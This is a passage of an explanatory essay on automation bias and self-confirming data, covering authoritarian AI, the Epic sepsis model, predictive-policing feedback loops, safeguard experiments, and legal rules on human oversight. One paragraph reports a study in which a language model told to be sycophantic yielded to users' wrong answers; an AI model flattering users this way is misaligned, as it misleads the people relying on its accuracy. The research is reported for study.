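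Farrell and colleagues point out that rulers who punish criticism receive little honest information about their own countries. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, seems to offer a way to learn what people think without elections or a free press. But the ruler's beliefs influence what the system measures, what goal it is given and how officials interpret the results. The system's output then appears to confirm those beliefs neutrally, and the ruler acts on it. If the police arrest more members of a group that the system has labelled disloyal, the new arrest records will make the group look even more disloyal.

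Democracies can have the same feedback loop, but people whom an algorithm treats unfairly have a better chance of exposing it through protests, courts or newspapers. In an autocracy, the algorithm may have the same bias as the officials, and critics risk prison for pointing it out.

One of their examples comes from China, where President Xi Jinping had credited big data and AI with helping to eliminate rural poverty. He later acknowledged that some officials had moved poor people into city apartments to improve the statistics. The example shows how officials can corrupt the data, but it also counts against the strongest version of the argument, since Xi eventually found out.

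*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) calls the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and points to research by the political scientist Eddie Yang as a proper test. Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a real model that a Chinese company used to judge how politically sensitive a post was. The model was less accurate because people who fear punishment do not write what they think, which leaves little dissent in the data for it to learn from. Adding more censored data hardly helped. Yang's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), adds that accuracy fell further during crises, when a government would need the model most.

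Yang's research supports the claim that repression spoils the data. It does not test whether rulers believe the results, because his model was built to find posts for censors, not to brief leaders. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that rulers are likely to believe them. Local officials may hide trouble when the capital wants stability and exaggerate threats when it wants vigilance, and an AI system can make the resulting numbers look like hard data. The paper gives examples of misuse, including officials in Henan province who reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. But it does not directly measure what leaders concluded from such data.

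Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI strengthens authoritarian rule by helping with some tasks, such as recognising a known suspect's face. A ruler could therefore get better at finding particular opponents while learning less about how many people oppose him.

### Whether a machine can report bad news

The main counter-argument is that a machine has no career or family to protect. A subordinate who fears prison may hide a failed harvest or a weak army, but a program that counts grain shipments will produce the same total whoever is in power. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a theory of why rulers might need such a source. As a ruler becomes more repressive, he has more to lose if he falls from power, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence. This makes serious mistakes more likely, and better-informed subordinates cannot stop them.

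Some evidence suggests that instructions can make a language model less likely to agree with a user who is wrong. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same model different instructions and then had a simulated user repeatedly press it to accept wrong answers. The model was right 81.9 percent of the time when instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, 59.6 percent with no special instructions, and 8.7 percent when instructed to be strongly sycophantic.

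Yang's experiment also offers some support. His censorship model became significantly more accurate when he added Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely. A ruler could in principle correct for his own censorship by using data from places he does not control.

But both remedies depend on the people who write the instructions, choose the data and decide whether to show the ruler the answer. If those people are afraid of him, the machine's lack of fear will not help much. A nervous official could ask the assistant for "the strongest evidence that the plan is working" and pass on an answer that is accurate but one-sided.

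The ruler also has to keep using a machine that contradicts him. In two further experiments, Naveed and Fain had about 400 people discuss policy questions or get help with emails. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although they changed their minds about equally often with each version. But strongly sycophantic instructions did not improve ratings over those of the ordinary model, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found their more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. A ruler might therefore settle for an assistant that disagrees occasionally but gives way when he insists.

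VRYAN's low scores agreed with what Andropov's advisers had already told him, though they may be an early example of bad news from a computer. The model could not have shown that the United States was not preparing to attack, which is the finding that would have contradicted KGB headquarters.

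## Hospital and police warning scores that repeat their users' suspicions

A hospital or police warning score can reflect its users' suspicions if it draws on records of what they have done. For example, when a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood test, the order goes into the patient's record. A program that uses the record may then raise the patient's risk score, so the high score the doctor sees is partly a result of her own suspicion.

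Such a score is of little use as a warning, even though it rests on an accurate record that the doctor ordered the test. Police forecasts can have a worse problem. They influence where officers patrol, and what officers find there becomes data for the next forecast, so the records become a poorer guide to crime.

### How suspicion gets into a sepsis score

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. The American company Epic sells it as part of its medical-records software, which covers 54 percent of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Hospitals want an early warning because sepsis is involved in about a third of US hospital deaths and its first symptoms are vague.

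The first version, released in 2018, gives each item in the record a fixed weight and combines the weighted items into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

Doctors' suspicions could enter this score in two ways. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect sepsis. When developing the model, Epic had also defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep Singh, a critic of the model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect built a model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes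 miss.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 hospital patients have sepsis. Doctors suspect it in 100 patients, including 40 of the 50, and order a blood culture, a test for bacteria, for each of the 100. A program that sounds an alert for every patient with a culture order, and for no one else, would detect 80 percent of the sepsis cases, and 40 percent of its alerts would be correct. But it would miss the same 10 cases the doctors missed, because it flags only patients they already suspect.

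The alert could also make a doctor overconfident if she mistakes it for an independent second opinion. If her suspicions are right 40 percent of the time, the probability that her patient has sepsis is still 40 percent after the alert, because the alert reflects only her decision to order a test. KGB headquarters made a similar mistake when it treated the reports it had demanded from RYaN officers as confirmation of its fears.

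### The first outside test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version of the Epic model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. They measured its accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model would have an AUROC of 1, and random scores would give 0.5. The Epic model had an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

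With the threshold at 6, the model produced alerts in 18 percent of stays (6,971) but missed 67 percent of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). Of the flagged patients, 843 had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. The paper originally gave this number as 15, and the journal corrected it in *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021).

Doctors had already given most of those 843 patients antibiotics promptly. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received them promptly. If the alert is meant to find patients whom doctors are overlooking, staff would have had to evaluate about 38 flagged patients to find one.

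Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms for ordinary doctors and nurses, as Epic said, but it would also have missed more than 67 percent of cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. Epic argued more convincingly that the model would probably have caught the 183 patients in real use.

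The model's accuracy was also low outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and found an average AUROC of 0.65, although results varied greatly between hospitals.

### Accuracy before doctors had acted

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested whether the model could identify patients with sepsis before their doctors did. They used scores from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020; 4.9 percent of the stays involved sepsis. They took the highest score from each stay because it determines whether an alert sounds. They repeated the analysis with three cut-off times.

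| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the definition and before any order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition. Alerts that came before any such order were correct 5 percent of the time, about the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so they gave doctors almost no information.

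News reports usually gave the lowest accuracy as 53 percent. That figure, from the same study, excludes only scores calculated after a blood culture order, so it includes some patients whose doctors had already ordered antibiotics or a lactate test.

Part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from patients' records containing less information early in their stay, rather than from the model's reliance on doctors' suspicions. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 clinical orders on record when the first order suggesting suspected sepsis appeared, compared with 79 when they met the definition of sepsis. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

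If having less data hurt both models equally, it would account for 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, leaving 0.06 for its reliance on doctors' orders. This estimate is rough because the models used different data, and having less of it may have affected them differently. Epic's model is proprietary, so the researchers could not examine it to settle the question, and they say only that they suspect its data encode clinicians' suspicions. Whatever the cause of the drop, the model was not identifying patients at Michigan before doctors began to act.

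The choice of cut-off time matters because doctors start treatment before a patient meets a formal definition of sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a definition that many models use. A model could predict sepsis several hours before the patient meets that definition and still be later than the doctor.

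### Whether a late alert can still help patients

Epic replied to the 2024 study by pointing to hospitals that had used the model in practice. According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, a spokesperson cited research in which the model reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44 percent and led to patients getting antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner.

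The best evidence for Epic's sepsis model is a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model used at 100+ hospitals has conflicting results* reports that in late 2019, emergency patients received either standard care or standard care plus an Epic alert and a notification to the department's pharmacist. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

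This result is compatible with Kamran's. A doctor may suspect sepsis and order antibiotics that take an hour to arrive. An alert to the pharmacist could shorten that delay even if the doctor already suspected sepsis. The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist's notification together, so it cannot show how much the score itself contributed. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study by Burgin and others in which the model did not lead to earlier antibiotics.

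### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version, according to Epic figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

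They tested the new version on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the definition of sepsis, and 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors had ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures. The small drop suggests that the new version depends much less on doctors' suspicions than the first did. The first version was less accurate at all four systems, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the definition.

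Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to clinicians, so the scores could not have influenced any orders. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It did not fall when they excluded scores after an order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores after the first lactate order. The model's inputs still include medications and procedures, so it may depend partly on what doctors do. But its precision improved in the lactate analysis, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed too.

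The overall AUROC also makes the task look easier than it is for patients on a ward. In 68 percent of the visits in Dutta's study, the emergency department treated the patient and sent them home. Almost none of these patients had sepsis, and it is fairly easy to give someone with a sprained ankle a lower score than someone with a severe infection. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

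False alarms remain a problem. At the four health systems, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that developed within the next 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a version without local retraining at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they checked throughout the stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The second method found about 24 false alerts for each true one.

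Hospitals often reduce alert fatigue by muting further alerts for a while after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Place-based predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where police will find crime. PredPol, the best-known program, treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, with each incident temporarily raising the forecast for its area. The records include both incidents that residents report and those that officers discover on patrol, and officers can discover crime only in the places they visit.

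*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the consequences with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows the district. Every day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the only officer to that district. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

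Suppose district A starts with 6 recorded crimes and district B with 4, perhaps by chance. Both districts have the same true amount of crime, and the officer has a 50 percent chance of discovering a crime each day, whichever district he patrols. Over 200 days he will record about 100 crimes. The table shows how those crimes would split between the districts, on average, under the urn's rule and two alternatives.

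| How the police choose a district | Records in A | Records in B |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the records | 56 | 54 |
| In proportion to past records | 66 | 44 |
| Always the district with more records | 106 | 4 |

Under the urn's rule, A's lead grows from 2 crimes to 22. Its share of the records is still 60 percent, but that share is now based on 110 records instead of 10. An analyst who did not know how the police had chosen their patrols would be much more confident that A was the more dangerous district.

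These are averages, and a run of early discoveries can shift the split toward either area. Ensign and colleagues show that when both areas have equal crime, the long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting records. With 6 starting records for A and 4 for the other area, A has about a 75 percent chance of getting more than half of the patrols in the long run. The split has only about a 20 percent chance of ending up within five percentage points of the correct 50–50. More data will not correct a wrong split, because the split determines where the data come from.

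The model amplifies even slight differences in crime rates. If an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding crime in one district and an 11 percent chance in the other, the model will eventually send practically all patrols to the second district.

### What the model assumes and how to correct it

The model records only the number of crimes and assumes that patrols do not deter crime. It also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. This last assumption favors the police, since real officers may be more willing to stop and search people in a district with a bad reputation.

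The basic model leaves out crimes that residents report. If these reports reflect true crime and are given any weight, patrols in the two equal districts return to a 50–50 split in the long run, according to the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive. When crime levels differ, reports reduce the distortion but do not remove it. In the paper's example of two areas of Oakland, California, the area with more estimated drug use should get 56.7 percent of patrols. It eventually gets all of them if the model uses only crimes that police discover, and about 60 percent if discovered and reported crimes have equal weight. But residents may be less likely to report crime in some districts than in others.

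Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered crimes before they enter the system, and discarding more from the district where police go more often. In the example, A receives 60 percent of the patrols, so the police would at first discard 60 percent of the crimes they discover there and 40 percent of those in B. Out of 100 discoveries, they would keep

A: 60 × 0.4 = 24

B: 40 × 0.6 = 24

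The two districts now add records at the same rate, and A's early lead gradually stops mattering. Police could apply this correction without knowing how the forecasting software works, because it changes only the inputs. In simulations, the correction moved both the urn model and PredPol toward the correct split. Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail if discovered and reported crimes do not follow the true rates.

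### Evidence from simulations of PredPol

"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing", by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, says in its abstract that researchers have "empirically shown" that predictive policing systems are susceptible to such loops. It relies on a simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of what would happen if police in Oakland used PredPol to look for drug crime. Ensign and colleagues ran a similar simulation with the same data, using PredPol's forecasting method and real historical records but generating the new crimes from estimates of drug use. The forecasts varied widely from one run to the next and did not settle on the correct split of police between areas.

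These simulations are good evidence that the method can create a feedback loop if police follow its forecasts and feed what they find back into it, but they don't show what happened in any city that used it. Real officers may ignore a forecast, patrol for other reasons or respond mostly to emergency calls, any of which would weaken the loop.

To find such a loop in a real city, researchers would need a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims. They could then check whether police records differed more from that measure after police began using the software. The risk of a loop is probably greatest for drug offences, which few people report, and smaller for burglary, which victims have reason to report.

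### How an alert can create its own confirmation

Hospitals can use their existing records to test whether a score merely repeats doctors' suspicions. Kamran and colleagues did this by excluding scores that came after an order. This test does not rule out a feedback loop, because an alert can change who counts as having sepsis.

Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if a doctor orders a culture and gives antibiotics at about the same time. Suppose the model produces an alert for a patient whose kidneys are failing for a reason other than infection, and the doctor orders a culture and starts antibiotics as a precaution. The patient now meets the definition of sepsis, so the false alarm goes into the statistics as a correct prediction. If the hospital later retrains the model on these records, the model will give similar patients higher scores.

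Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, since clinicians at all four health systems were seeing the alerts. They think the effect was probably small because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version was introduced. But the hospitals had been using alerts from the first version for years, so the rate could have stayed the same even if alerts had already affected the records. The new version's alerts could not have influenced the silent tests by Dutta and Tuttle.

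The definition also hides some of the model's failures. If the doctor does not suspect sepsis and the model gives a low score, the patient may never receive a culture or antibiotics. A patient who dies of an unrecognised infection goes into the data as someone without sepsis, and the low score counts as correct.

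## Safeguards that have been tested and rules that require them

Researchers have run many experiments on how to make people question a machine's advice, but far fewer on how to make an organisation notice a stale record or a wrong premise. Similarly, most of the relevant laws and military rules require a person to oversee the machine, but cover in less detail whether that person has any independent information to check it against.

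### Training with an aid that fails

People learn more from seeing a machine fail than from hearing that it might. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, when it missed two of ten faults.

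In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent missed it too, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid fail, though each group had only about ten students. When the aid missed another fault later, the difference almost disappeared (22 against 18 percent), because the first group had learned from one real failure to keep watching. The training is therefore most useful where the first failure could be a disaster.

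That training did not help students catch wrong advice. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the reverse. Students who saw false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but watched no more closely when the aid gave no alert. Trainers therefore need to include both false diagnoses and missed faults. Even that may not be enough, since a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair in the later experiment had looked at every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong.

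The drawback was that students who had seen the aid miss faults did more work. In quiet periods, they looked up information about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 times for the others.

Skitka tested simpler remedies in her experiment with 144 students. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or giving the pilot a second crew member. Students who were taught about automation bias and its two errors followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

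Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They are right that neither can eliminate it, but both experiments show that training can reduce particular errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* suggests how much bias can remain after training. All 44 doctors in the trial had training in AI, yet those who received some wrong recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower, after statistical adjustment, than those who received only correct ones.

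### Accountability and pay

In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. Wilkins cites this experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance, but accountability had no significant effect when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed it on professional pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people.

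*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that accountability lacks empirical support as a safeguard. This conclusion was based mainly on one experiment with 93 people, in which emphasising responsibility did not make them check an AI's assessments of job candidates more thoroughly. The review covered only studies published since 2015, so it left out the positive result from 2000.

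What people are accountable for also matters. KGB officers had to answer for missing an attack but not for raising a false alarm, and they reported almost everything.

Over-reliance can be a rational response to the way an organisation rewards its staff. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *p* the probability that the person would be right working alone, *e* the cost of the person's effort, and *s* the stakes, meaning the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. A person who cares only about the payoff will follow the AI whenever

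*a* ≥ *p* − *e* / *s*

Suppose someone working alone would be right 80 percent of the time, earns 6 pence for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and dislikes the effort of solving a problem as much as losing a penny. That person does better by following an AI if it is right more than 0.80 − 1/6, or about 63 percent, of the time, so an AI that is right only 65 percent of the time is worth following. If the reward were 60 pence, the threshold would be 78 percent. The stakes in this formula are the decision-maker's own, which may be small even when the stakes for a patient or a benefit claimant are very large.

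Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses on 180 people who classified distorted images with an AI's help. The first rewarded every correct answer that participants worked out themselves, and some pursued it even when this reduced their accuracy. The second applied only when the AI had low confidence, and it reduced over-reliance and improved results. However, the second bonus would not encourage anyone to check wrong answers that the AI gave with high confidence.

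### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had one group choose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, made another wait for the suggestion, and showed it to a third only on request. According to Romeo and Conti, the experiment had 199 participants, who chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Taken together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, and when the AI was right, people did about as well as with explanations. But participants found the methods more demanding and liked them less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the methods that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating.

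*AI Watchdog* (2026), however, cites a study in which three similar interventions failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also reduce accuracy. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists in which seeing the advice first improved diagnoses overall, but wrong advice also influenced the doctors more. Doctors who decided first sometimes kept to their own judgement when the AI disagreed, and could come to trust it too much when it agreed. Such excessive trust is a particular danger with a score that draws on the doctor's own suspicions.

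A written first judgement also lets an investigator see later whether the machine changed the person's mind. The public evidence on the Minab strike is not enough to establish whether that happened.

### Explanations and signals of confidence

An explanation helps if it makes the advice easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. According to Romeo and Conti, participants solved mazes. Following a marked route to see whether it hits a wall is much easier than finding the route.

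*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports compatible results from 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged the quality of tutors' responses, which is harder to check. Written reasoning from the AI made them more likely to accept both its correct and incorrect judgements.

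In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked alone, and others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms.

| Form of advice | Accuracy of the model's advice | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
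| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points |
| List of five possible diagnoses with reasons | 65% for its first choice | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped doctors find the model's errors. But the step-by-step advice was also right more often, so some of the gain may have come from better advice rather than better checking.

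Doctors can also be shown how far to trust each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

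This is one of the more promising results, but the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The traffic light is also automated advice, so if all the models had learned the same mistake, it would show green for a wrong answer, and the doctor would have even less reason to check.

More information can also change how often people follow a machine's advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. Richer displays had this effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right in 75 percent of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so they rejected about 28 percent of the correct advice and 39 percent of the wrong advice, a fairly small difference. Even if every rejection of wrong advice had led to the right answer, they would have been right in only 64 percent of trials, so they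 would have done better by always following the AI.

### Remedies for bad data and bad premises

There is almost no controlled evidence on remedies for bad premises in strategic warning. Surprise attacks are too rare for anyone to compare governments that used a remedy with those that did not, so the case for them rests on logic, accidents and related experiments.

One remedy is to list indicators that would count against an attack and to record when expected signs are absent. Suppose a sign appears before 60 percent of attacks and in 20 percent of ordinary periods. Seeing it multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.6/0.2, or 3. If someone looks and does not find it, the odds change by a factor of 0.4/0.8, or one half. An analyst watching for five such signs, all independent, who finds one and confirms that four are absent should multiply the odds by

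3 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ ≈ 0.19

The odds of an attack have fallen by about four-fifths. An office that counts only positive reports would triple them on the same evidence.

The logic is sound, but analysts may not apply such methods well. In 2019 Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested a related technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with several explanations. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. Analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. The rival-explanations method that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed after the war scare has not had even this much testing.

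Checks on the age and source of data have not been directly tested either. The closest evidence is from the study of job candidates in Romeo and Conti's review, where people checked more after learning that the AI could make errors. An experiment could fairly cheaply put records known to be stale into a training exercise and count how many the planners caught.

Independent channels have better support from experience, since separate sensors exposed the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980. How much they help depends on how independent they are. If two sensors each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and their faults are unrelated, both will do so on the same day only once in a million days. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that affects both, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once in 10,000 days. Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing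 more attacks. If each independently detects 99 percent of attacks, both will detect only about 98 percent.

A second person is not necessarily an independent channel. Skitka's co-pilots saw the same aid as the pilots and did not reduce their errors.

Testing a score on data from before its users acted can reveal whether it merely reflects what they already suspected, as it did with the first Epic sepsis model. The test costs little because hospitals already have the records. It can identify the problem but doesn't correct it, and no trial has shown that patients do better in hospitals that require such tests.

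### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must enable those people to

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation
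- stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output"
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

Under the Act, these measures should be appropriate and proportionate. A separate article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

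High-risk uses include hiring, access to public benefits, some police work and many medical devices. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to VRYAN's successors or to Maven.

These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

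Romeo and Conti cite legal scholars who think the Act does not deal adequately with automation bias. Skitka's results partly support them, because making people aware of the bias did not reduce omission errors in her experiment.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate checks are important because adding a second crew member helped little in Skitka's study.

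### Military and nuclear commitments

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military systems but is not legally binding. It calls on states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias." Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024.

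They also quote a provisional text of May 2025 from the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, under which states would "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias." This is broader than training, but "as much as possible" leaves each state to judge its own efforts. The group deals with weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, so a targeting aid whose recommendations an officer approves would probably fall outside its subject.

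Nuclear commitments concern human control rather than automation bias. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. It made a similar statement with Britain and France that year. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence law passed the following month made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision.

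The 2022 promise is the most relevant to warning systems because it also covers the information that reaches the president, which Podvig thinks assurances of human control tend to neglect. The statement with China covers only the decision. A later administration can replace the policy in the 2022 review, while the law remains in force until Congress changes it. Russia was not a party to any of these statements, and none of them provides for inspections.

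### Whether a human decision is a real safeguard

Requiring a person to decide may achieve little if that person cannot or will not disagree with the machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, writes that a human in the loop can create "a false sense of security." Expertise does not fully solve this problem. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 27 radiologists in which even the most experienced group was right about 82 percent of the time when the AI was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong.

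Reminders can also fail. Tesla's driver-assistance system warns drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but the driver in the system's first fatal US crash in 2016 had ignored several of these warnings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add more prominent alerts and suspend the system for inattentive drivers. US regulators opened an investigation into the new software four months later.

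Human intervention can make matters worse. Kahn notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer is more reliable than they are. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that researchers should compare a person using AI with the AI alone, as well as with the person alone. Judged against the AI alone, the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* were a poor safeguard.

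But that comparison treats all errors as equally harmful. Those participants rejected correct advice about 2.1 times for every time they rejected wrong advice. Their review would still be worthwhile if following wrong advice did more than 2.1 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, and if each rejection of wrong advice prevented that harm. This is a strong reason to let a person veto an air strike that the military can postpone while it checks the target again. It is a weaker reason to let a doctor overrule a cancer test, because a missed cancer may do more harm than an unnecessary biopsy.

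Jovchevski and colleagues defend human judgement for a different reason. They argue that operators have a duty to judge for themselves when the stakes are high, and that deferring to a machine fails that duty even if it gives better results on average. They propose tools that slow the operator down and show possible objections to the machine's advice. A patient might object that the doctor's main duty is to get the diagnosis right.

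Kahn argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to make human oversight work, because they can control staff training, test their systems and set the rules for using them. The West Point results are consistent with her argument but do not prove it.

An organisation can measure whether oversight works by having trainers plant wrong recommendations in an exercise and count how many the staff reject, along with how many correct ones they reject. Counting how often staff override the system is not enough, because a low number could mean either that the system is very accurate or that nobody is checking. Trainers should run the exercise on a separate system, because in 1979 test data in the live system made NORAD's screens show a false Soviet attack.
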